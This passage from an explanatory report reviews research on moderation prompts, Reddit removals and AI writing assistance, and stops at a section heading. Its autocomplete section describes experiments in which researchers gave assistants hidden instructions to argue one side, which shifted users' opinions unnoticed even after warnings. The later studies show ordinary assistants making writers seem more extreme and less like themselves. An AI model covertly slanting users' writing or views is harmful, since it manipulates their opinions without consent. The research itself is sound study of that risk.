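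Katsaros and colleagues argue that prompts do not necessarily silence people, because total replies did not fall. The prompted group averaged 201.5 replies per person and the control group 198.8. These figures make it unlikely that people broadly withdrew from conversation, but they are weak evidence on whether particular opinions were lost. Cancelled drafts amount to only 0.17 replies per person, while the standard error of the difference in total replies, a measure of chance variation, is 2.5. The total would therefore not have shown the loss even if every cancelled draft had contained an opinion that was lost for good.

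The researchers also did not measure how many inoffensive opinions disappeared because of false alarms. Before the experiment, they had five people judge each of 1,929 tweets that met the conditions for a prompt. Majorities judged 5% of these tweets not toxic. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,000 drafts above would be false alarms. If writers cancelled those as often as the rest, four or five inoffensive drafts would disappear. The true number could be lower, because people who know their reply is harmless have good reason to ignore the prompt. It could also be higher if people who write harmless replies are the most likely to heed a warning.

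The judges counted a reply as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Most such speech is lawful, and a rude reply can contain a serious political opinion. The experiment measured how much offensive language disappeared, but not how much lawful opinion went with it.

### Prompts in private messages

Twitter tested one prompt design on public replies. In *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) built a phone keyboard that could show prompts in any app. They asked 575 adults in the UK to answer six provocative threads in imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. The keyboard used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They set a threshold of 0.6, low enough to include borderline messages.

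Researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of eight prompt designs. The designs varied in whether the prompt appeared during typing or after the person pressed send, whether it imposed a 30-second delay, and whether it showed the toxicity score or gave a general warning.

Participants in the prompted groups wrote 203 messages that triggered a prompt. On average, toxicity scores fell by 0.27 between the flagged draft and the sent message, while the control group's scores barely changed. About 62% of the flagged messages were below the threshold when sent.

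This effect is much larger than Twitter's, but the participants were answering invented relatives and strangers for a study, so they lost nothing by giving up an insult. Many of the messages were also barely over the threshold.

The results on prompt design are less clear. Among prompts without a delay, those that appeared during typing left messages 0.15 points less toxic than those that appeared after people pressed send. Yet people were more likely to revise a message when the prompt came after they pressed send. These findings are hard to reconcile, and either could be partly due to chance, because there were only about 25 flagged messages per group on average. Showing the score made no measurable difference.

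Warner and colleagues also interviewed 17 participants and found that some people vent by typing angry messages they never intend to send, which the researchers call "phantom messages". A prompt during typing interrupts this venting, and some participants worried that the software would record their words. An unsent draft is therefore not always a silenced opinion, and Twitter's 90 cancellations may include messages that users never meant to post.

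Other participants described something closer to self-censorship. One had tried to write so that the prompt would not appear again, and asked "why I should water myself down" to make a point. Another said that if someone suddenly became polite mid-argument, she would suspect the keyboard was the reason. Widespread use of such tools could make sincere politeness less believable, even from people who never saw a prompt.

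### Chatbots and invitations to be curious

A conversation gives people more time to reconsider than a single warning does. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to stop posting abuse. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit forums to invite users whose comments had been removed and rated highly toxic by Perspective, and 893 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to a chatbot that used one of several approaches, such as telling stories, explaining the forum's norms or encouraging reflection.

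The first wave of chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many became defensive. Of the conversations, 29% included hostility and 12% included some self-reflection. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them open with a broader question about behaviour online. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. But only 9% of people invited to the second wave agreed to take part, compared with 20% in the first, so the two waves may have attracted different people.

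Despite this reflection, in the four weeks after the removal, people assigned a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in average comment toxicity, the share of toxic comments or further removals. They also commented about as much as before, so the conversations did not measurably silence them.

Some participants nevertheless saw the project as an attempt to control speech, and one accused the bot of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns". People who had posted more abuse beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the chatbots may have reached mainly people who had little abusive behaviour to change. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, and a better chatbot might do more. Still, the result shows that a thoughtful conversation is poor evidence that someone's behaviour has changed.

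Platforms can also influence what people post without criticizing anyone. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,282 US adults to try a new social media app. Participants discussed energy and climate for 15 minutes with accounts that, unknown to them, were all AI bots. The control group saw an ordinary app with the prompt "What's on your mind?" A second group was told to ask questions and "spark curiosity". A third group was given the same instructions, along with an input box with the prompt "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button in place of "Like".

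The share of posts containing a question mark rose from 52% in the control group to 75% in the second group and 79% in the third. Average toxicity fell from 0.043 to about 0.03. The drop was statistically significant but tiny in absolute terms, because the bots were polite and there was little abuse to reduce.

The redesign had no detectable effect on the number of posts, the toxicity of comments, how much people enjoyed the app, or their intellectual humility (willingness to admit that they might be wrong). But comments per person fell by roughly 12%, from 4.64 to about 4.1. Neubrander and colleagues suggest that people wrote fewer but more thoughtful comments, since total writing time did not fall significantly, but they did not measure thoughtfulness.

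The rise in questions can be read as greater openness, or as homogenization because the posts became more alike in form. A question can also leave the writer's stance unstated. Someone who would have written that a carbon tax is unfair might instead ask who would pay for it. The researchers did not record participants' stances, so they could not tell whether people became more curious or just rephrased their opinions as questions.

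### What people do after a removal

Removing a post is a stronger measure than a prompt, because the writer has no choice. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, involving 9.3 million users. It compared three kinds of account that notify users of removals: bots, moderators' personal accounts, and shared "modteam" accounts, which hide the moderator's identity.

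They call a sharp fall in posting "self-censorship". To measure it, they take the natural logarithm of the number of posts after the removal divided by the number before, counting the removed post among the earlier ones. If x is this logarithm, the self-censorship score is

1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))).

A user who made ten posts before the removal gets a score of 0.07 if they make ten in the same length of time afterwards, 0.16 if they make five, and 0.66 if they make one. The score measures withdrawal but not its cause, so people who were afraid to post get the same score as people who lost interest or found another forum. People who post as often as before but avoid a subject get a low score, although they fit the usual meaning of self-censorship better.

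Scores averaged 0.085 lower after removals by bots than after removals by modteam accounts, and 0.072 lower than after removals by personal accounts. Users whose posts a bot removed were also the most likely to keep posting without further violations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, while a modteam account feels like an institution that nobody can argue with. Both are plausible, but the researchers had no data on what users thought.

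The average score also varied with the reason for the removal. It was 0.081 for formatting mistakes and 0.145 for harmful or illegal content. Even the higher score suggests that most people did not withdraw sharply.

Warm and positive messages were associated with fewer repeat violations, while long explanations were associated with more, especially after harmful content. Only 33 of 480 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on the kind of violation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

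The comparison is observational, and moderators may handle the worst or most disputed cases themselves and leave the rest to bots, which would make removal by bots look gentler than it is. The gap remained within each broad category of violation, but cases within a category can differ a great deal. About half of the removals were for problems with the account rather than the message, such as the account being too new, and only about 1% were for harmful or illegal content. The study is therefore better evidence about how people respond to routine rules than about the suppression of opinions.

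Closing a whole community drives more people away. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hate speech and abuse. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed regular users of 15 of these forums and found that 15.6% stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with under 2% in a comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic.

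Reddit has also used a milder measure called quarantine, which hides a forum from search and shows a warning before anyone enters. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) covers two quarantined forums. The number of newcomers fell by 79.5% in one and 58% in the other, but existing members' use of misogynistic or racist language hardly changed.

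### How neutral rules could favour the majority

Removals also affect people whose own posts stay up. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, use a mathematical model to show how a rule that ignores political opinion could still discourage a political minority. The title refers to Noelle-Neumann's theory, which attributes silence to fear of isolation, but in this model the cause is the reactions that writers expect.

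The model has a majority group and a minority group, and some people in each write toxic posts. The platform removes a share of the toxic posts regardless of their politics and never removes a civil one. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other side, and α, from 0 to 1, is the weight readers place on politics rather than toxicity. Writers enjoy likes and are hurt by dislikes. How much a dislike hurts is set by ω, between −1 and 0, and at −1 it hurts as much as a like pleases.

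The decision to post depends on a simple sum:

benefit of posting = reach × average reaction + personal motive

Reach is the chance that a reader sees the post, and it falls as the number of posts grows. The personal motive varies at random between −1 and 1. People post if the benefit is above zero, so the probability of posting is (1 + reach × average reaction) / 2.

Suppose the majority has 70% of users, α is 0.5 and ω is −1. A reader from the writer's own side likes a civil post with probability 0.5 and dislikes it with probability 0.25, for an average reaction of +0.25. A reader from the other side likes it with probability 0.25 and dislikes it with probability 0.5, for an average of −0.25. Across all readers, a majority writer can expect an average reaction of 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = +0.10. For a minority writer, the proportions are reversed and the average is −0.10.

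When the platform removes toxic posts, fewer posts compete for attention, so the reach of every civil post rises, say from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase produces the result because it multiplies a reaction that is positive for majority writers and negative for minority writers.

| | Majority writer | Minority writer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Chance of posting at a reach of 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
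| Chance of posting at a reach of 0.6 | 53% | 47% |

The majority writes more and the minority less, even though nobody has removed a civil post or treated the two sides differently. Each changes by only half a percentage point. The model shows that neutral rules can have unequal effects, but it gives no reason to expect large ones in a case like this.

The result also depends on the parameter values. With a 70% majority and ω at −1, moderation has opposite effects on the two sides only if α is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Below that range, it encourages civil posts from both sides, because even opponents react fairly well to them, and above that range it discourages civil posts from both. If dislikes hurt less than a quarter as much as likes please, both sides write more whatever the value of α.

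It therefore matters whether a platform also removes hostile replies. In the model, the platform removes toxic posts but not reactions, so minority writers gain a larger audience without any protection from its hostility. Bao and Liu say that removing hostile replies would be like making dislikes hurt less, and that the polarizing mechanism would still operate within the relevant range of values. In the example above, though, a large enough reduction in how much dislikes hurt would reverse the result for the minority.

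They also consider a platform that shows posts mostly to like-minded readers. This shields minority writers from hostility but shrinks their audience, and it can encourage toxic posts when moderation is weak.

The model has not been fitted to data, and the closest experimental evidence suggests that filtering offensive content does little to change how users behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. This is evidence against large effects on what people write, though neighbours may be less politically divided than the groups in the model.

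### False alarms and the people they affect

Bao and Liu assume that the platform never mistakes a civil post for a toxic one. Real classifiers do make such mistakes, and the main objection to prompts and automatic removals is that these mistakes affect some groups more than others. A classifier that associates certain words with abuse may flag a joke between friends, a post in a dialect where those words are mild, or a slur reclaimed by the people it targets.

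Twitter admitted in *Tweeting with consideration* that its early prompts often failed to distinguish offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter. It then adjusted the system to account for reclaimed language and how often two accounts interacted, according to Adgully's *Twitter Launches Updated Promts for Offensive Comment Alerts*. The BBC's *Twitter tells users to be nice and think twice before replying* covered the wider launch that followed.

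One participant in the keyboard study described swearing in sympathy with a friend whose partner had cheated. Another had received abuse from people who avoided swear words and so "just got to carry on saying whatever they liked". A classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary therefore interrupts people who speak bluntly and misses insults in polite language. Warner and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removals may disproportionately affect Black and transgender users.

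Twitter's 5% rate of false alarms is an average that could conceal large differences between groups. In an invented example, one group writes 10% of all flagged drafts, and 20% of its flags are mistaken. If the rate for everyone else is 3.3%, the overall rate is still 5%, but the first group's flags are wrong six times as often. Katsaros and colleagues published no breakdown by dialect or group that would rule out such a gap. Even a breakdown might understate the gap if the people who labelled the tweets misread the same expressions that the classifier did.

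For most users, false alarms would have been rare. People in the control group each wrote about two drafts that met the conditions for a prompt, out of roughly 200 replies. If 5% of those were false alarms, the average person would see about one for every 2,000 replies. A writer whose everyday language the classifier often mislabels as abuse would see many more, and might conclude that the platform disapproves of how they speak. Current language models can take a whole conversation into account, which should help with banter, but none of these experiments used one to trigger the prompts.

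Supporters of moderation reply, reasonably, that abuse also silences people, often from the same groups. They argue that reducing it could lead more of them to speak. Bao and Liu cite a study by Thomas and colleagues (2022) in which about 22% of online creators said they withheld content to avoid negative reactions. If moderation reduced that fear, it could enable more speech than false alarms suppress.

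There is little evidence that this happens. In Twitter's experiment, 2.9% of the replies to tweets by the prompted group were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. This small benefit went to the people who had triggered the prompt rather than the people they had been about to insult. The Nextdoor trials found no change in behaviour, although an overall average could miss a change among the few people who receive most of the abuse.

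Twitter chose at random which users saw prompts, so chance also influenced who received a milder reply or none at all. Researchers could therefore have tested directly whether prompts changed how much the intended recipients went on to post, both overall and within the groups that suffer most from abuse and from false alarms.

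## Laboratory experiments with deliberately biased autocomplete

Autocomplete supplies wording, which posting prompts don't, so it might change which opinion a person publishes and even which one they hold. Researchers can't test this by observing everyday use, because they don't know what a user would have written alone. So Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and several colleagues built assistants that deliberately favour one side and assigned them to writers at random.

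### Is social media good for society?

Earlier experiments had found that slanted suggestions could affect film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such suggestions could also affect opinions on public issues. Their 1,506 US participants read a mock Reddit thread asking whether social media is good for society, and each wrote a reply of at least five sentences. About a third wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, a third with one that criticised it, and the rest with none. The assistants ran on GPT-3, which is several generations behind current models.

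The hidden instruction before the participant's text produced the intended opinion at first, but when someone argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions shifted to the writer's view. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the chosen side. With both instructions in place, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended view, compared with 62% when the participant had begun the sentence and the model only finished it. An ordinary assistant has no such second instruction, so it would probably go along with a determined writer more often.

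The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds of a favourable sentence by 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and the critical assistant multiplied the odds of a critical one by 2.0 (1.79 to 2.24). Doubling the odds raises a share of 28% to about 44%, not 56%.

Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner, so the researchers compared the assistant's effect on faster and slower writers. They scored each sentence as −1 (bad for society), 0 (both or neither) or 1 (good), and averaged the scores for each post. Posts written with an assistant differed from the control group's by 0.29 on average, about half a standard deviation. The difference was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so the effect was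 not confined to people who rushed. The larger difference among faster writers doesn't prove that haste made them easier to influence, because accepting suggestions itself saves time.

In the survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The effect on the posts was more than twice as large. The two measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who judged public opinion by these posts would probably have overestimated how far it had moved.

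Since the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain the result. However, the researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because they feared that people who had stated a position would stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and even these answers leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Results that depend on a participant's original opinion are therefore approximate.

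The main experiment covered one topic, chosen because people had mixed views on it and were willing to deliberate. The team later repeated the experiment with a different topic and saw a similar influence, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to five policy questions in two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 participants.

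| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topics | Standardized testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms, fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Direction of the bias | In favour of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| When participants gave their opinions | After writing | Weeks before writing and again afterwards |
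| Comparison groups | No assistant; a list of the AI's arguments, shown before writing | No assistant; a warning before writing; an explanation afterwards |

The tool looked like an ordinary word processor and offered continuations of about 24 words as participants typed. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

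Participants later rated the issue from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". Dolan reports that in the first experiment, those who had used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. Since this is an average of whole-number answers, it could mean that almost half the participants moved one step, or that almost a quarter moved two steps, from "not sure" to a clear "yes".

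Press accounts give no margin of error for this 0.45-point shift. If the three groups were of equal size and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible for a divisive question on a five-point scale, the 95% margin would be about 0.15 points either way. The true effect could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the shift. Measured in standard deviations, the shift would also be nearly twice as large as the survey effect for social media. The topic, the model and the interface all differed, so any of them could account for the larger effect.

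In the second experiment, the researchers could compare each person's answer with their earlier one, which Jakesch and colleagues could not do. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not. Writing an essay about fracking was therefore not enough to change people's minds in a consistent direction. But the assistant for each topic had only one slant, so the experiment doesn't show whether opinion on fracking would have moved as readily the other way.

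### The same arguments as a list

An assistant that suggests arguments also informs people. Someone might learn of a benefit of standardized testing from a suggestion and reasonably change their mind. If biased autocomplete influenced people only in this way, it would be no more troubling than a one-sided leaflet.

This is why the first experiment included a group that saw the AI's arguments as a list before writing without assistance. The autocomplete group's attitudes shifted more than the list group's. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded only that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence. The later version also attributes part of the effect to people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing.

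The first conclusion is safer than the second. The autocomplete tool let participants accept text, but it also differed from the list in other ways. Participants saw the list once, before they started, and could have skimmed it or forgotten it. The suggestions appeared while they were looking for something to say, and each one continued the sentence on the screen. Any of these differences could make an argument more persuasive even if nobody copied it. A stricter test would show one group the same suggestions at the same moments, but in a side panel with no way to insert them.

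Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a given policy, and compared using it with reading an expert's story. A participant might describe waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants, with autocomplete supplying some of the details. Co-writing moved attitudes further than reading, by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on protecting satellites from cyberattacks. But the expert stories described different events, such as a new therapy curing a girl's cancer in the one on science funding. The difference therefore combines the effects of co-writing, personalization and plot.

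In the science funding experiment, co-writing's advantage over reading was 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and close to zero among the rest, so co-writing may have the most influence where people have not yet formed a view. But knowing an issue apparently doesn't protect people completely. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that opinions shifted on all of the topics Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied, including the death penalty, which most Americans have heard arguments about before.

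### Why writing might change a person's mind

Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to identify a psychological mechanism. Williams-Ceci described three possible mechanisms to Dolan, all based on the finding that changing what people write can change what they think.

- **Cognitive dissonance:** People feel uncomfortable when their text and their opinion disagree, so they adjust the opinion.
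- **Self-perception:** People who are unsure what they think look at what they wrote and infer their opinion from it.
- **Biased scanning:** Writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion.

A multi-lab replication of a classic dissonance experiment offers some evidence for choosing between these explanations. Students who wrote an essay supporting higher tuition fees were more likely to change their attitude than students who wrote a neutral essay, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. But it made no difference whether they had chosen the topic or been told to write about it. Standard dissonance theory requires choice, because people following orders have no reason to feel uncomfortable. Self-perception has a similar problem,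 since an essay written on instruction reveals little about its writer's opinions. Biased scanning does not depend on choice, so it fits the replication best, although the experiment did not test it directly.

Dolan reports that attitudes also shifted among the participants in the first experiment who had the assistant but accepted none of its words, about 30% of that group. Biased scanning fits this finding because it requires only that participants read the assistant's arguments. Dissonance and self-perception explain it less easily, unless the suggestions influenced what these participants typed themselves.

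Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants" who had accepted none of the suggestions. This could mean that those participants' own attitudes shifted, or only that the average shifted when they were included. If 70% of people moved by 0.64 points and the other 30% did not move at all, the average would still shift by about 0.45. Both Dolan and Scientific American, however, report that the attitudes of people who accepted no suggestions did shift.

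The participants who accepted no suggestions also selected themselves into that group, which makes their shift hard to measure. In the social media experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true for standardized testing, those who accepted none were more opposed to testing from the start, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate how far their views shifted.

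### From producing ideas to judging them

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues help explain how someone could reject a suggestion's wording and still absorb its argument. Each of the 19 participants wrote about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately joined a video call with a researcher, who replayed the writing session, paused whenever a suggestion appeared, and asked what the participant had been thinking. Replaying the session makes these accounts more reliable than memory alone, though people can still misjudge their own reasons.

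In standard theories of writing, people first search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. In the interviews, the researchers found a different sequence of three stages, which they call reactive writing.

The first is a loss of attention. Suggestions appeared when people paused to think. One participant, a trained writer, was composing the next thought when a suggested sentence appeared, and said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". The participant tried typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

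Writers then decided whether to accept the suggestion, usually based on whether they agreed with it rather than whether it was what they had meant to say. Many had a low threshold for accepting. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because, although negative, "they weren't wrong". Fluent prose also encouraged acceptance. Some participants took it as a sign of expertise, and one began pressing tab to accept suggestions before reading to the end.

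Finally, writers shortened the suggestions, swapped words and added examples from their own lives, but generally kept the underlying idea. Suggestions they rejected could also influence what they wrote. One participant disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions about social media and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestions still determined the subject of the argument.

To see whether this happened on a larger scale, the researchers analysed keystroke logs from the social media experiment. On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers estimated that people spent at least 37 of those 110 seconds evaluating suggestions.

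They then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or contact with friends. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it as people who saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only the words people typed themselves were counted. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-written words about it.

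These figures cover both people who accepted some text and people who accepted none. What people wrote could also have influenced the suggestions, because autocomplete continues what is already on the page, so someone writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups does not have this problem. It shows that the mix of topics in the essays generally shifted away from the control group's and toward the assistant's. For example, 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions were about addiction and distraction, and that topic took up 14.5% of the essays written with it.

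Judging by the logs, writers with the same assistant also seem to have become more alike. When the researchers plotted every sentence by its meaning, the control group's sentences were scattered across the map, while those written with the critical assistant clustered on one side and those written with the favourable assistant on the other. Drift and homogenization therefore seem to have occurred together, although the plot doesn't measure how much the spread fell.

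The logs come from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they show how its effect might have arisen but do not independently confirm it. The interviews are new evidence from a small group.

### Why warnings did not help

Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. In the newer experiments, roughly three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the social media experiment, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed. The question probably exaggerates how unaware people were because it combines reasonableness with balance, and a person can find each suggestion reasonable while noticing that they all favor the same side.

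Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would reduce its effect, as similar warnings had done in research on misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither group's views shifted measurably less than those of people who got no warning. Naaman concluded that "nothing helped", in a remark quoted by Scientific American.

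That may be slightly too strong. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly among four groups, and their opinion changes had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 0.17 points. The experiment could easily have missed a warning's effect if it reduced the shift by only 0.1 points. On those assumptions, the experiment does rule out that a warning removes most of an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

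Reactive writing may explain why. A warning about misinformation leads people to look for false claims, but many of the assistant's suggestions were true or at least defensible, and its bias lay in the arguments it left out. A writer can honestly judge whether they agree with each suggestion and still end up with a one-sided essay. If the warning comes afterwards, the arguments are already in the writer's mind. If this explanation is correct, the notices under many chatbots about checking for mistakes would do little to counter slant.

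Williams-Ceci proposes trying warnings next to the biased suggestion itself. Bhat and colleagues would change the tool instead, so that it completes a sentence only when the writer's direction is clear and puts new ideas in a sidebar, ideally several at once. Naaman's own solution is to write down some thoughts before asking an AI for help. All three proposals are reasonable guesses, but the experiments so far have not tested them.

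### Paid writers, strong bias and a single session

These experiments tested whether biased autocomplete can change opinions, so the researchers made the bias strong. Audits of ordinary models also find political leanings, but few assistants argue for one side in almost every sentence. The interface also offered a new suggestion at nearly every pause. The strong bias and frequent suggestions probably made the effect larger than it would be in an email program. But participants used the tool only once, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, whereas many people use such tools every day. Nobody can tell from a single session whether repeated small influences add up, level off or lead people to ignore the suggestions.

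Participants in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, writing on an assigned subject for an imaginary audience. People who write to persuade their neighbours or their employer have more reason to make sure the text matches their views. But plenty of everyday writing is also hurried and unimportant to the writer, and the experiment may represent that kind of writing quite well.

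Participants might also have guessed the aim of the study and answered to suit it. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the key question among unrelated ones. The warnings about bias strongly hinted at the study's purpose, yet warned participants shifted their opinions about as much as the others. If the shift came mainly from participants answering to suit the study's aim, the warnings should have made it larger, or smaller if they made participants wary.

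Naaman told Science News that a biased model could decide an election, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That number may be right, but moving one point on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily change how someone votes, and none of these experiments measured what people did after the survey.

None of these studies measured how long the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues thought it was probably temporary. They later explained the experiment to 1,469 participants and gave them a balanced overview of the arguments, so a later survey would have measured the correction as well as the original effect.

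The nearest evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from chatbots that argue with people openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), moral judgments were still different after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. If the effect of autocomplete faded at the same rate as in the British study, a shift of 0.45 points would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.19 after a month. It might fade faster, because the writing task was short and nobody made a sustained case, or more slowly, because people who believe they thought of an argument themselves have little reason to discount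 it later.

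## Experiments with ordinary assistants that were given no opinion to push

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers told the assistant which side to argue. Most people write with general chatbots that have no such instruction, and the two main experiments on these chatbots seem to contradict each other. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help made writers seem more extreme. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that people who relied heavily on AI wrote more neutral essays.

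### Writers usually preferred the AI's paragraph

In June and July 2025, Röttger and colleagues recruited 1,501 UK adults who matched the census by age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 that had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for eligible citizens. For each proposition, participants went through the same steps:

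1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. They received a paragraph from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which had seen only the rating, only the bullet points or only the written paragraph.
5. They edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
6. They chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

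The experiment randomly assigned both the model and the input it received. When that input included the written paragraph, the model was instructed to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing the length.

Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Saving effort can't explain their preference for the AI's paragraphs, because they had already written their own. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

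To test whether the AI simply expressed people's views better than they could, the researchers asked writers and readers the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' answers matched the writers' own less closely when the readers had seen the AI version. So the text that writers preferred gave readers a less accurate picture of them.

As in the autocomplete experiments, participants had little at stake in what they wrote, so people might edit more carefully in real life. But the participants were not indifferent to the subjects, since their median rating of how much an issue mattered to them was 65 out of 100.

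### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 UK adults then rated the paragraphs blind on 29 qualities, with about ten people reading each one. The main comparison is between each writer's own paragraph and the edited AI version. It leaves out cases in which writers preferred their own, since they would probably not have published the AI version. Including those cases made no real difference.

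| How the writer or text seemed | Average change with AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.3 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.7 |
| Angry | −3.2 |

Readers also thought that the writers using AI were richer, better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. The odds that a reader took a writer for a native speaker were about four times as high if the writer used AI.

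All 29 differences were statistically significant, but with 2.9 million ratings almost any difference would be. The 0.7-point fall in openness is too small to matter much. The 4.3-point rise in extremity is also modest, but it changed what writers seemed to believe, and they might mind that more than a change in how clear they seemed.

Writing can become more extreme without drifting toward one side. Suppose readers place four writers' own paragraphs at 30, 40, 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and AI moves each one four points further from the middle, to 26, 36, 64 and 74. The mean is still 50, so neither side has gained, but the standard deviation rises from about 16 to about 20. Readers would see a more divided public, although nobody had changed their mind.

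In other ways the writers became more alike. Readers' ratings varied significantly less for the AI versions on 22 of the 29 qualities. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5. This may be partly because ratings have less room to vary as they move towards the top of the scale. Even so, readers would find it harder to tell a firm conviction from a passing thought by its tone.

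The three models had almost identical effects. Averaged over the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the change was 8.4 points for Claude, 8.4 for ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. What the model received from the writer mattered more:

| What the model received | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 5.9 |
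| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.5 |

The input was assigned at random, so it must have caused this difference. Writing a full draft first roughly halved the distortion.

### Warning the writers, then instructing the model

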